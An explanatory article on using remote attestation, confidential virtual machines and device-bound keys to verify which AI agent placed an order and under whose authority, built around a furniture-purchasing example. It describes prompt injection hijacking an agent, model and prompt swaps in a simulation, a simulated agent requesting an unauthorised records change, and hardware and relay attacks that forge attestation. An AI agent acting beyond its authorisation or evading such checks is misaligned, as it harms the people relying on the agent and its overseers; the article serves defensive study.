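# Can hardware attestation and device-held keys verify which AI agent acted, and what it did?

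## The claims to be checked and the parts used to check them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the steps toward a goal and carries them out through tools such as a web browser, a payment service or a code repository. When an agent acts on another organisation's systems, that organisation receives a network message that anyone with the right password or access token could have sent. Security hardware can add two kinds of evidence about the sender. In remote attestation, a chip or a protected area of a processor signs a report of the software a machine has loaded. The hardware can also hold a signing key that it uses but does not export, so a valid signature can be traced to one device.

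For example, a company's purchasing agent might order 40 office chairs from a supplier at 120 euros each, for a total of 4,800 euros. The agent runs on a server that the company rents from a cloud provider, and a purchasing manager has given it permission to buy furniture. Before shipping the chairs, the supplier wants to know how much of this it can verify.

The supplier can verify very little if nothing is added to the order. It sees an account name, a network address and the text of the order. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the party observing an agent's action cannot tell which model vendor, session or customer account is behind it. The vendor has logs of the session but cannot see what the agent did outside its own systems. The paper's example is the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and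 contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed anomalous activity in one of its own evaluations. Nobody knew whose agent it was until the two investigations were connected.

### Seven claims in "this agent did it"

The supplier's question breaks into seven:

1. Which machine sent the order?
2. Which software was running on it?
3. Which model chose the action?
4. Which agent was it, meaning which running copy, with which instructions and tools?
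5. Which person authorised it?
6. Which exact action did it take? (These 40 chairs, at this price, once.)
7. Did the action serve that person's wishes?

Published frameworks usually distinguish fewer claims. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for a way to establish "which agent did what, on whose behalf, and with what authorisation". In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) separate the trained model, the configured agent, the running process and the delegated authority, and warn that treating these as the same thing leads to mismatched solutions. The longer list is useful because each claim on it can be true while the next one is false.

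If an intruder replaces the purchasing program on the server that the company registered with the supplier, an order can still come from the registered server but not from the company's software.

An agent's program can also match the approved one byte for byte and still send its questions to a different model. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested this in a simulated federation of organisations whose agents held signing keys and certificates. They ran most attacks 75 times, across five agent models, five wordings and three repeats. Checking the agent's key and certificate stopped a swapped model in 0% of trials, because neither had changed and the substitute did the task it was given. When the receiving side compared the running model with the approved one, it stopped the swap every time. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026)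 identifies the same gap through a design example. It follows one email from a support agent through an identity check, a permission check and a signed log, and acknowledges that none of these steps establishes which model or tool descriptions the agent was using.

Even if the purchasing agent is running the right model, someone may have edited its system prompt, the standing instructions that tell it what to buy and from whom. In the same simulation, attacks that altered the prompt failed 27% of the time with no defence, because the model happened to refuse, and 100% of the time when the software compared a fingerprint of the prompt with the approved one.

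A genuine agent in its approved configuration may still request something nobody has authorised it to do. One of Nguyen and Husain's agents passed the key, certificate and configuration checks, then told another organisation's agent to mark a student as graduated in that organisation's records. A separate permission rule blocked the change. With that rule, 71% of such attempts were stopped, up from 16%. The rule missed the rest because it applies only to the particular database call it matches. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), on a national identity layer for agents in China, therefore treats the link from action to agent and the link from agent to person as needing separate proof.

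Even if the manager's permission is also real, someone who recorded the agent's order can send it again. The supplier then has two orders worth 9,600 euros, of which the agent placed only one.

The last gap is the hardest to close. The agent may have sent exactly this order, once, under real authority, because a web page it was reading contained planted text telling it to buy 40 chairs when the manager wanted four. This technique is called prompt injection. The hijacked agent is genuine and correctly authenticated, but it is following an attacker's instructions. Nguyen and Husain's checks made almost no difference here: 51% of injections were stopped with no defence and 52% with all the blocking checks on. That average covers a range from 0% on two models to 93% on another. The models were old ones, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the 52% is a poor guide to current agents. The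 simulation also contained no security hardware, but it is useful for showing which check bears on which claim.

### Hashes, signatures, certificates and nonces

Most of the proofs rest on four pieces of cryptography. The first is a hash function H, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits for the common SHA-256. The glossary in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards institute's rules for online authentication, requires two properties of it. It must be infeasible to find an input that gives a chosen output, and infeasible to find two different inputs x and y with H(x) = H(y). The hash therefore works as a fingerprint of the data, and changing an order from 40 chairs to 41 changes its hash.

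A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign the data, usually by signing its hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. By NIST's definition, a signature protects authenticity and integrity and helps prevent the signer from falsely denying it later. It doesn't keep the data secret or prevent replay, so the recorded order in the example above would still carry a valid signature. The check shows that something able to use the private key signed these bytes, so a thief who has copied the key can also produce valid signatures.

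A public key is only a number, so the supplier needs a reason to believe it belongs to the purchasing company. A certificate is a statement, signed by an authority, that a given key belongs to a given name. A higher authority may certify that authority's key, and so on up a certificate chain to a key the supplier already trusts. NIST's *Glossary* calls this last key a trust anchor. The supplier trusts it without a further certificate because it was built into the supplier's hardware or software, or delivered by a separate secure route.

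A nonce guards against replay. The supplier sends a fresh random number, which the other side includes in what it signs. A recording of an earlier response fails the check because it contains an old number.

### What the hardware adds

A measurement is the hash of a component, such as firmware, a program or a model file, recorded when the machine loads it. A quote is a signed report of measurements, with a field for data the caller supplies, such as a nonce. The checker compares the measurements with reference values, which are the known hashes of approved software.

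Two kinds of hardware produce quotes. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip, or a firmware equivalent, that stores keys and records measurements that other software on the machine must send to it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the processor that shields running code and data from the rest of the machine. Cloud providers mostly offer TEEs as confidential virtual machines, which run entirely inside the TEE so that the provider's own software cannot read or alter their contents.

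Either can hold a device-bound key, a private key that the hardware uses but does not export. This restriction matters more for an agent than for a person. Authentication, which means proving who is at the other end, traditionally uses three kinds of factor: something the person knows, such as a password; something they hold, such as a phone or security key; and something that is part of the body, such as a fingerprint. Under NIST's *Digital Identity Model*, a PIN and a password together are still one factor, because both are things a person knows, and a fingerprint counts only in combination with a physical device.

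Those rules are written for human subjects. An agent has no fingerprint, and whatever it knows is data that someone can copy along with the model itself. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can ensure a running copy is the only one unless it is tied to hardware. That leaves possession, and a device-bound key shows possession of the machine. The manager can use all three kinds of factor, for instance by unlocking a passkey (a key pair for signing in to one service) with a finger.

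### The parties to a check

The standard vocabulary for remote attestation comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that standardizes most internet protocols. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, names three main roles. The attester, here the purchasing company's server, produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises that evidence. The relying party, here the supplier, uses the appraisal to decide whether to ship the chairs. The verifier relies on an endorser, typically the chip's manufacturer, to vouch that the hardware measures and signs properly, and on whoever supplies the reference values.

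Birkholz and colleagues describe two routes the evidence can take. In the passport model, the server shows its quote to a verifier, gets back a signed result, and presents that result to any supplier it deals with. In the background-check model, the server gives the quote to the supplier, which forwards it to a verifier of its own choosing. One organisation may also fill several roles, which affects whom the supplier has to trust. A supplier that runs its own verifier has to trust the chip maker and the source of its reference values, but if it accepts results from a verifier run by the purchasing company, it is again relying on that company's word.

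The meanings of these terms vary between fields. NIST uses "verifier" for the party that checks a person's login. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "attestation" more broadly, for any verifiable claim about an agent, a tool or a piece of content that a counterparty can use without trusting the issuer's word. Vendors who advertise "agent attestation" may mean it in this broader sense, with no chip involved.

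### Who might be cheating

Five adversaries could stand behind a false order, or behind a true one that somebody later denies:

- An outsider has no access to the company's machines. This person may hold a stolen password, forge an order, or record a genuine one and resend it.
- Malware on the machine runs beside the agent. It may be unable to copy a device-bound key and still be able to have the hardware sign with it.
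- The operator, meaning the company that runs the agent, controls the machine or cloud account, the agent's instructions and its tools. It might disown an order it regrets, or run a cheaper model than the one it has promised.
- The cloud host controls the physical server and the software underneath the company's virtual machine. Without a TEE it can read and change the agent's memory.
- Someone who feeds the agent text needs no access and no key. A product page, an email or a supplier's catalogue will do.

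*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) uses a similar scheme but adds two adversaries: another customer on the same physical server who spies through shared hardware, and a compromised agent among several that work together. The paper describes TEEs as designed to defend against the cloud host, but as offering almost no protection against planted text. Attestation can establish what code and model are running, but a hijacked agent still runs the approved code and model.

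The operator, who owns the machine, is an unusual party to guard against. When an employee signs in to a bank, the device's owner is the one being protected. Here the supplier needs evidence it can trust even if the machine's owner is dishonest, which is why Birkholz and colleagues want device owners, in many cases, to be unable to extract or alter the keys that sign evidence. This is hard to achieve with software alone. Nguyen and Husain's package relies on reports from the calling agent's own host, and they acknowledge that it cannot detect false reports from a compromised host.

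The table shows the seven claims alongside the three kinds of proof the supplier can use. The last kind is an approval signed by a person, either with a passkey or as a mandate. A mandate specifies what the agent may do, where, and until when.

| Claim | Quote from a TPM or TEE | Signature by a device-bound key | Approval signed by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Is the signing hardware genuine, and whose is it? | Was the key created inside this device, and can it leave? | On which device did the person sign? |
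| Software | Do the measurements cover everything that could alter the order? | Which programs on the machine can use the key? | Did honest software show the person the request? |
| Model | Does any measurement cover the model, even when a vendor hosts it? | Would the signature look different after a model swap? | Can an approval name a model? |
| Agent instance and configuration | Do the measurements include a prompt and tools that change after start-up? | Does each agent have its own key, or do many share one? | Does the approval name one agent, or does it work for whoever holds it? |
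| Person | Can a quote carry any evidence about a human being? | Who enrolled the key, and on whose behalf? | Was the right person present, or only their device? |
| Exact action | Does the quote contain the hash of this order? | Did the key sign the order, or only open the connection? | Did the person approve this order, or a limit it falls under? |
| The person's wishes | Can approved software still follow planted instructions? | Can a hijacked agent obtain a valid signature? | How much harm fits inside the permission given? |

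## Checking the machine and the software it loaded

An intruder who controls a server can make it misreport which software it runs, so the supplier cannot rely on the server's own report. Remote attestation avoids this by recording each program, before it starts, in hardware that the program cannot later rewrite.

### Measured boot and the TPM quote

A computer starts in stages. Firmware on the motherboard loads a boot loader, the boot loader loads the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel starts everything else. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one and sends the hash to the TPM before handing over control. The TPM keeps a running record in registers that go back to a fixed starting value, here zero, when the machine restarts. Software cannot write a value of its choosing into one of these boot registers. It can only extend the register, and the TPM does the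 arithmetic:

new value = SHA-256(old value followed by component hash)

Real values are 64 hexadecimal characters long, so a toy hash makes the effect easier to see. It joins the old value and the component's hash into one eight-digit number, divides that by 9,973 and keeps the remainder as the new value. If the register holds 4127 and the boot loader's hash is 6318, the joined number is 41,276,318 and the new value is 8044.

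| Component loaded | Hash, approved machine | Register afterwards | Hash, altered machine | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (restart) | | 0000 | | 0000 |
| Firmware | 4127 | 4127 | 4127 | 4127 |
| Boot loader | 6318 | 8044 | 1740 | 3466 |
| Kernel | 5592 | 3374 | 5592 | 9417 |

Only the boot loader differs between the two machines, yet the register ends at 9417 instead of 3374. The altered boot loader can't remove its own hash, because the firmware recorded it before the boot loader ran. It could still report a false hash for the kernel. Reporting 9522 brings the register back to 3374 with the toy function, but finding such a value is infeasible with SHA-256. The first piece of firmware runs before anything can measure it, so the verifier has to trust the machine's maker for that piece.

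A single number can't show which component changed, so the server also keeps a log of every component and its hash. Nobody has to protect the log, because the verifier runs the logged hashes through the formula, and an edited log will not produce the value in the register.

To collect the evidence, the verifier sends a nonce. The TPM signs a quote containing the nonce and a hash of the chosen registers, using a key that it will not let other software apply to a made-up quote. The verifier then makes four checks, in this order:

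1. **Certificate.** Does a chain of certificates connect the signing key to a TPM maker the verifier trusts, and has anyone revoked a link in it?
2. **Signature.** Did that key sign exactly these bytes?
3. **Nonce.** Is it the number the verifier has just sent?
4. **Reference values.** Do the registers match approved software?

Each check depends on the one before it. Anyone can make a key and sign with it, so the signature means little until the certificate connects the key to real hardware. Anyone could have sent a correct nonce in an unsigned message. A register value that matches the expected one doesn't show the machine's current state if it was recorded before an intruder got in.

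According to Wisehart's *Remote Attestation* (2026), the owner of a group of servers can learn this way, after a restart, that a machine has the expected hardware, firmware, kernel and initial files and, on some set-ups, the expected main file system. Measured boot differs from secure boot, which lets a component run if it carries an acceptable signature. A malicious driver with a valid signature passes secure boot, but it changes the measurements. Measured boot stops nothing by itself, though, and the altered machine in the table starts normally. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM standard, therefore says that the verifier must have something to grant or withhold, such as the shipment in the furniture example.

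### Confidential virtual machines

The purchasing agent runs in a virtual machine on rented hardware. The virtual machine runs on the provider's hypervisor, the software that lets one physical server run many customers' virtual machines. A quote from that server's TPM can identify the hypervisor, but the supplier would still have to trust that software.

A confidential virtual machine removes the hypervisor from the list of trusted parties. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain how AMD's version works. (They write from Confidential.ai, a company in this business.) A small separate processor on the chip, the AMD Secure Processor, holds the encryption keys and does the measuring. As the hypervisor loads the virtual machine's starting contents, one memory page at a time, the secure processor computes:

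new digest = SHA-384(old digest, hash of the page, its address, its type, its permissions)

This is the same kind of chain as in a TPM, except that the chip hashes the pages itself instead of relying on software to report them. Changing a byte, moving a page or loading pages in a different order changes the final digest. A typical launch digest covers the virtual firmware, the kernel, its start-up settings, a small initial file system and the processor's starting state.

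When the supplier sends its nonce, the virtual machine requests a report from the secure processor over a channel that the hypervisor cannot read. The signed report is about a kilobyte and contains the launch digest, the versions of the chip's firmware, a set of policy flags and 64 bytes that the caller supplies. One flag must show that debugging is off. The 64 bytes can hold the nonce, or a hash of an order, a longer document or the key that the virtual machine uses for its network connections.

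The report's certificate chain has three levels. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key for a processor family, and that key signs the key of a single chip running a specific firmware version. The chip derives its signing key from a secret fused into the silicon and from the firmware version, so a firmware update gives it a new key. The verifier should keep its own copy of AMD's root certificate, because an attacker on the network could substitute a fake one during a download. It checks the chain, the revocation list and the report's signature before checking the contents.

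A minimum firmware version keeps out machines with known vulnerabilities, but a verifier that raises its minimum on the day of a release may also reject servers that have already updated. Those servers may still be signing with the key for the previous version while AMD makes the new certificates available.

These checks don't show the supplier who is renting the machine. The report normally includes a number unique to the chip, which becomes useful once somebody has recorded that the purchasing company's agent runs on that chip. Some cloud providers prefer not to reveal the number, and AMD lets them sign with a provider-level key instead. The report then shows that the chip is a genuine AMD chip, but not which one. The Trusted Computing Group says customers can be somewhat reassured when the chip maker and the cloud operator are separate companies, because the two would have to collude to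 cheat. That separation disappears when cloud providers make their own chips, as they increasingly do.

Christer and Rezabek's *Attestation Capabilities of Trusted Execution Environments in the Wild* describes how Intel's TDX reaches the same result in two stages. The virtual machine receives the nonce and requests a local report, which the processor produces with an authentication code that can be checked only on the same physical machine. A separate protected program, the quoting enclave, then checks that code and replaces it with a signature that outsiders can verify. The verifier checks the signature and then two sets of registers, one recording the virtual machine's initial contents and the other recording code and data measured while it runs.

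### The GPU's report

Large language models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory and firmware. If the purchasing company runs the model itself, the main processor's report leaves out the GPU, which does most of the computation. Forough and colleagues distinguish NVIDIA's H100, whose confidential mode protects data in GPU memory, from processor-only TEEs that can use a GPU but leave the data exposed there.

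An H100 GPU holds a signing key that NVIDIA certifies. The GPU uses this key to sign a report of its firmware and settings, together with a nonce. The verifier then makes the same four checks, with NVIDIA at the end of the certificate chain.

The virtual machine has to link the two reports, because checking them separately leaves a gap. A dishonest host could present a genuine confidential virtual machine alongside the report of a genuine GPU in another building, while sending the agent's data to an unprotected card. Both reports would be valid and fresh. Newer accelerators support an encrypted connection that, as the Trusted Computing Group explains, ends inside the confidential virtual machine rather than in the host's operating system. If the GPU driver inside the virtual machine authenticates the card with the key behind the card's report, and sends no data until that report passes, the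 supplier can rely on the virtual machine's measurement, provided that it covers the driver. The virtual machine can also put a hash of the GPU's report into the 64-byte field in its own report, which links the two for anyone who reads them later.

### What the two kinds of hardware cover, and for how long

| | TPM | Confidential virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures at start-up | Firmware, boot loader, kernel and whatever else earlier stages report | Memory contents and processor state at launch |
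| What does the hashing | Mostly software on the machine | The chip and its own firmware |
| Who cannot touch the running agent | Nobody with control of the operating system or hypervisor is shut out | The hypervisor, the host's operating system and staff who work through them |
| Whom the supplier still trusts | The makers of the TPM and firmware, and everyone with administrator access | The chip maker, whoever physically holds the server, and the software inside the virtual machine |
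| Changes after start-up | Visible only if software keeps extending the registers | Absent from AMD's launch digest; visible in TDX's runtime registers if software records them |

Trusting whoever physically holds the server carries a real risk, because De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (*DDRop*, 2026) forged TDX reports with a small device on the memory bus.

Neither kind of hardware automatically shuts out the operator. The purchasing company builds the virtual machine's image, and if that image includes a remote login, the company's staff can alter the agent after launch without changing the digest. So the supplier needs the reference value of an image that someone it trusts has checked for remote logins and similar access.

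The last row of the table is probably the most troublesome for agents. Asad and colleagues explain that a launch measurement omits file systems that the machine mounts later, code that it downloads and anything that changes while it runs. An agent's libraries, prompt and tool descriptions often arrive in these ways. Its operator can cover some of them by including a hash of the whole disk in the measured start-up settings, so that the kernel checks every block against it. TDX's runtime registers can record files loaded later, and so can a virtual TPM that runs inside an AMD confidential virtual machine at a higher privilege than the operating system.

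These methods check files, but an attacker who exploits a bug in the running agent can take it over in memory without changing any files. Requesting another report doesn't help much, because an AMD virtual machine compromised after launch will return the same launch digest as before, with a fresh nonce and a valid signature.

### Stale evidence and missing reference values

The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the measurement it covers may be weeks old. Some systems don't ensure even a recent signature, because they create the evidence before a connection begins, attach it to a certificate and reuse it. Sardar (2025) notes that such evidence is not fresh for each session and carries no information about the software's integrity at run time. Similarly, in the passport model, a server that passes its check at nine o'clock and is compromised at ten can keep presenting the nine o'clock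 result until it expires. The supplier has to choose a maximum age for results, and a shorter limit requires more frequent checks.

A verifier needs to add new reference values and remove old ones as software changes. A routine kernel update changes the launch digest, and a verifier without the new value will reject a good server. The Trusted Computing Group warns that in large AI installations one false failure signal can cause hardware worth millions to be rejected, which gives operators a strong reason to loosen the rules. But if the verifier never removes old values, someone can start an old image that still has its security holes and pass the check.

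AMD offers a way to shorten the list. The owner of an image signs the digest it expects, and the secure processor starts the virtual machine only if it matches. The report then identifies the key that authorised the launch, so a verifier can accept anything from that signer without tracking every version, though it must also trust the signer to withdraw bad ones. Without this feature, an altered image starts normally, and a verifier can detect the change only by reading the report.

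Someone also has to determine the correct digest. The most convincing way is to build the image from its source code and hash the result, which works only if every build produces identical bytes. Asad and colleagues give examples of what prevents this, including a compiler whose output varies, a library without a fixed version, and a timestamp inside a file. If the supplier cannot reproduce the build, it has to get the expected digest from the purchasing company. A match then shows that the company runs the image it named, but gives the supplier no information about what that image does.

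For the same reason, Trusted Computing Group says that a software hash is meaningful only if it is backed by something such as an audit or a public copy of the program. It recommends listing published programs in a transparency log, a public record that nobody can change without detection. The log makes it hard for an operator to run a malicious build and hide it later, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone has read the code.

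### Evidence from a different machine

A quote can pass all these checks and still describe a different computer from the one the supplier is connected to. An impostor can forward the supplier's challenge to the real purchasing server, get back a genuine, fresh quote, and present it as its own. The nonce doesn't prevent this relay attack because the real server has answered the supplier's challenge.

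The obvious place to fix this is the connection. Most internet connections use TLS, the protocol behind "https". In its opening handshake, the two ends exchange temporary public values and derive shared secret keys from them. The server also proves that it holds the private key for its certificate. "Attested TLS" adds a quote, and its security depends on when the quote is made and what the quote's data field contains. *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) reports replay and diversion attacks on designs that attest before the handshake, diversion and relay attacks on designs that attest during it, and no known attacks on designs that attest after it.

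Diversion means the client ends up at the wrong genuine server. In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) found it in Intel's RA-TLS and in a proposed internet standard, both of which send attestation evidence in place of an ordinary certificate. The client learns that it has reached a protected machine with the right software, but not whose machine it is. If the agent image is widely used, any other customer's copy could pass for the purchasing company's. The client needs to check a certificate as well as the attestation to tell the copies apart.

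*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) examined seven ways of tying a quote to a handshake in progress and found that none prevented relay. The analysis used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. Each candidate put one or more of the following into the quote's data field: a random number from the client, a value derived early in the handshake, and the server's public key.

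The reason is partly timing. The key that encrypts the actual order depends on the handshake up to the server's final message. A quote sent inside the handshake must exist before that message, so it cannot cover the key. At best it can cover the earlier key that encrypts the handshake itself. In March, Sardar (2026), in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation and Proposed Solution in Post-handshake Attestation*, asked a group of cryptographers at the Internet Engineering Task Force whether that would be enough. The answer is less settled than the paper's title suggests.

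How much access an attacker needs depends on the design. If the quote contains only a nonce, forwarding is enough. If it contains the server's public key, the attacker must also obtain the matching private key. That was the case in Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI. *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, says that extracting the key could require physical access to the server or an attack that leaks secrets from the processor. With the key, an attacker could impersonate the protected service and receive data meant for it. The flaw affected versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel hardware, and no patch existed when the entry appeared in March 2026.

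An attacker may also be able to guess a key rather than steal it. The AMD chip signs the caller's 64 bytes without interpreting them, so a valid report does not show that the virtual machine generated its key properly or that it alone holds the key. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues point to a fault in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return numbers that were not random enough while signalling success. They do not claim that the fault broke any particular attested connection.

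Privasys has since archived its handshake-based versions, in September 2026, and moved to attestation after the handshake. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its own vulnerable version in July. The September draft still lists Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI system as vulnerable. A later notice, OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026), names only those earlier versions, which suggests that newer ones have a fix. Meta's design had passed a security audit by the firm Trail of Bits, but the audit did not use formal methods.

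The draft also compares severity scores and concludes that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing. The Cocos AI flaw scored 7.5 out of 10, while a well-known attack on AMD's memory protection scored 5.3. This comparison is weak evidence because attacks that require physical access receive lower scores under this system, and two serious hardware attacks in the same table have no score. The formal results are a better reason to avoid these designs.

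Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, work out what an attacker needs in order to read a request that a client believes only a protected service can see. Let T be the ability to pass as the service, usually by holding its certificate key. Let R be access to a live protected machine that the client's policy accepts, and B a copy of the secret that the attestation vouches for. Either of two combinations is enough:

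T and R → the attacker can read the request

T and B → the attacker can read the request

The first combination also requires the attacker to get the request out of that protected machine, which is easier when the policy accepts any genuine hardware. Many designs use one long-lived key for both the certificate and the attestation. An attacker who steals that key gets both T and B, and can then use an ordinary computer to impersonate the protected one.

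### Tying the quote to the connection

The proposed repair finishes the normal handshake first. Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, describe it for either end of a connection, so the supplier's server could demand evidence from the purchasing agent. The supplier sends a request with a nonce. The agent's virtual machine then uses the TLS exporter, a standard function that derives an extra value from the secrets of the current connection:

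exported value = TLS-Exporter("Attestation", nonce, 32 bytes)

data field = Hash(public key followed by exported value)

The hardware signs a quote containing this data field. The supplier computes the hash from its own end of the connection and compares it with the one in the quote. An impostor in the middle has one connection to the supplier and another to the real agent. The two connections have different secrets, so the hash in the real agent's quote does not match the supplier's.

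The repair works only if the identity key originates inside the protected hardware and stays there. The virtual machine must also run the TLS software itself, and the measurements must cover that software. Only approved code may request quotes, because an intruder who could request a quote over any value could get one over the value the impostor needs. In practice, however, many cloud services end TLS connections at a gateway in front of the virtual machine. The gateway can then read the traffic unless, as Gu and colleagues describe, a second encrypted channel runs through it to the protected machine.

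Gu and colleagues' system, TLSLatch, leaves existing applications unchanged. It attests that the server's temporary key for the current connection came from inside the virtual machine, and it holds back the client's outgoing data until the check succeeds. They tested it on a server with Hygon's confidential computing hardware. One-kilobyte requests finished 57% to 66% faster than with a nested encrypted tunnel, and 64-megabyte requests finished 44% to 82% faster than with a commercial design that encrypts the data a second time. TLSLatch still adds some overhead compared with plain TLS.

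Attesting after the handshake creates a gap in which the connection works but the check has not yet passed. According to the November 2025 minutes of the IETF's *SEAT* working group, which is developing these standards, Paul Wouters asked how to stop an application from using the connection too soon. The draft requires both sides to agree that attestation succeeded before they exchange data. It also forbids resuming old sessions, since a resumed session could bypass the check.

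The argument over timing continues. In August, Sheffer (2026) was still revising *Attestation in TLS/DTLS*, a design that attests during the handshake, although Sheffer is also an author of the post-handshake draft. That design now also includes a later attestation step. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues reply that the later step may stop relay attacks, but that the earlier one then only adds complexity. "No known attacks" is also a weaker claim than a proof, and in March Sardar asked whether the repair needed a further proof in a more demanding mathematical model.

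Most of this analysis assumes that the server is the machine being checked. In the furniture example, the agent usually opens the connection, which makes it the client, and the formal results on relay during the handshake do not cover that case. *PRA-TLS* (2026) does. Its design uses TPM signatures to attest a client program, and its formal verification covers replay, tampering, forgery and relay. The relay property ties the identity of the client's machine to the code running on it, so an attacker cannot use a genuine program on one machine to authenticate a connection from another.

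## Deciding whether the hardware's signature can be trusted

The checks described so far assume that the attestation key never leaves the hardware and that the hardware signs only measurements it has actually made. Since 2025, researchers have broken both assumptions on current server processors, in some cases with fully updated firmware. A verifier therefore has to decide which valid signatures to accept.

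### What a stolen attestation key allows

If an intruder takes over the purchasing company's server and starts an altered image, the chip's quote shows the alteration, and the company can wipe the machine and start again. But an intruder who has copied the chip's attestation key can use any ordinary computer to write and sign a report with the approved measurements and the supplier's nonce. The certificate, signature, nonce and reference values all pass, even though the approved software never ran in a protected machine and may not have run at all.

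Tying the quote to the connection doesn't help either, because this relies on the hardware signing only for approved code. A forger with the key can put any value in the quote's data field.

Each key belongs to one chip, but many verifiers accept a signature from any genuine chip. If the supplier is one of them, a forger can claim to be running the approved image by signing with a key from a second-hand server that the purchasing company has never used. An outsider would still need the company's account or certificate to place an order in its name. The company already has both, so a stolen key is most useful when the company operating the agent is itself dishonest. It could promise a protected agent with a particular model, run something cheaper on unprotected machines, and use one stolen key to sign false attestations for all of them.

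Some attacks leave the key in the chip but make the chip sign a false measurement. The attacker must then keep using a machine it controls, and a firmware fix can stop the forgeries. Other attacks steal secrets from a virtual machine whose quote is correct, possibly including the key the agent uses to sign its orders.

### Attacks with physical access

Confidential servers encrypt their memory, but *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) explains that this encryption is in some ways weaker than Intel's earlier version for PCs. Intel gave up some protection to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Three attacks published in 2025 exploited the weaker design by placing a small device, called an interposer, on the connection between processor and memory.

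WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with DDR4, the older type of memory. Both broke SGX, an Intel technology that protects single programs instead of whole virtual machines. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice about the third attack, describes them as specific to the company's third-generation Xeon processors. WireTap's equipment cost about 1,000 dollars, according to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment. Its forged quotes looked like those of a genuine protected program.

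The Battering RAM attack cost less than 50 dollars and could both read and change memory. It also falsified attestation on SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines. KU Leuven (2025), the university behind the work, said an attacker might reach the server through data-centre maintenance staff or large-scale government surveillance, and that the attack could leave no trace.

TEE.fail, disclosed in October 2025, extended this kind of attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang and colleagues spent less than 1,000 dollars on equipment, compared with an estimate of around 170,000 in earlier work. On a fifth-generation Xeon server, they extracted the key that certifies the machine's other attestation keys and could then sign any SGX or TDX report they chose. According to Intel's notice, the result also applies to fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors.

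The server's status was "UpToDate", so a verifier that required current firmware would have accepted its reports. Intel has indicated that an update cannot change the memory encryption on existing processors, and the researchers expect the weakness to last for the foreseeable future.

On an AMD Zen 5 processor, they recovered a signing key from cryptographic software inside a confidential virtual machine, despite a recent AMD defence that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor. They did not extract AMD's own attestation key, but a stolen signing key could be almost as bad for the furniture supplier. If the purchasing agent keeps its order-signing key in the virtual machine's memory, a thief can sign orders elsewhere while the real server continues to produce correct attestation quotes.

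TEE.fail also undermined the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs without breaking the GPU's key. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine GPU report from another computer as if it came from their own. The link between a GPU report and the machine using the card depends on the processor's quote, which the researchers could forge. They demonstrated this on two applications, one of them a chat interface for a language model, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any hardware protection. A supplier relying on such evidence to learn which model chose the action could be wrong about the machine, the software and the model.

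The price has since fallen further, to under 200 dollars for the DDRop device, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). An attacker who controls the server's software needs one brief visit to install the device and can do the rest through software. De Meulemeester and colleagues explain that the processor can verify that its memory is encrypted but not that it is current, so an attacker can pass off old contents as new. On Intel TDX, they used this to give a malicious virtual machine the launch measurement of a legitimate one. The processor then signed a valid report containing the false measurement, even in the stronger of TDX's two memory-protection modes.

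### Attacks through the host's software

Some attacks need no physical access. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret from AMD's EPYC 7003 (Milan) processors, the first to support SEV-SNP. They needed full control of the host's software and the ability to replace its firmware, both of which AMD's design assumes an attacker may have.

The result is serious because AMD relies on a one-way chain of hashes to keep the signing keys of different firmware versions apart. In simplified form:

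seed for version n − 1 = Hash(seed for version n)

Firmware at version 20 can compute the seeds for version 19 and below, but it would have to reverse the hash to get the seed for version 21. An attacker who breaks old firmware should therefore get only old keys, and a verifier can reject reports signed with them by requiring a newer version. The chain starts from the root seed, so anyone who has that seed can compute the key for every version. Shen and Qin could forge reports for any firmware version, including ones AMD had not yet released.

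Some clouds use a provider-level key instead of the chip's own key, but this has the same problem. AMD's system protects the delivery of the provider's key with the chip's key, so the provider's key also depends on the chip's key being secure.

Shen and Qin reported the first stage of the attack to AMD in January 2026 and the extraction of the seed in April. AMD replied on 29 April that one of its experts saw no need for action, because the attack required the first stage, which used a flaw AMD had already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), a bulletin published on 12 May, describes the first stage as a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that is impossible on newer firmware. The bulletin does not mention the root seed.

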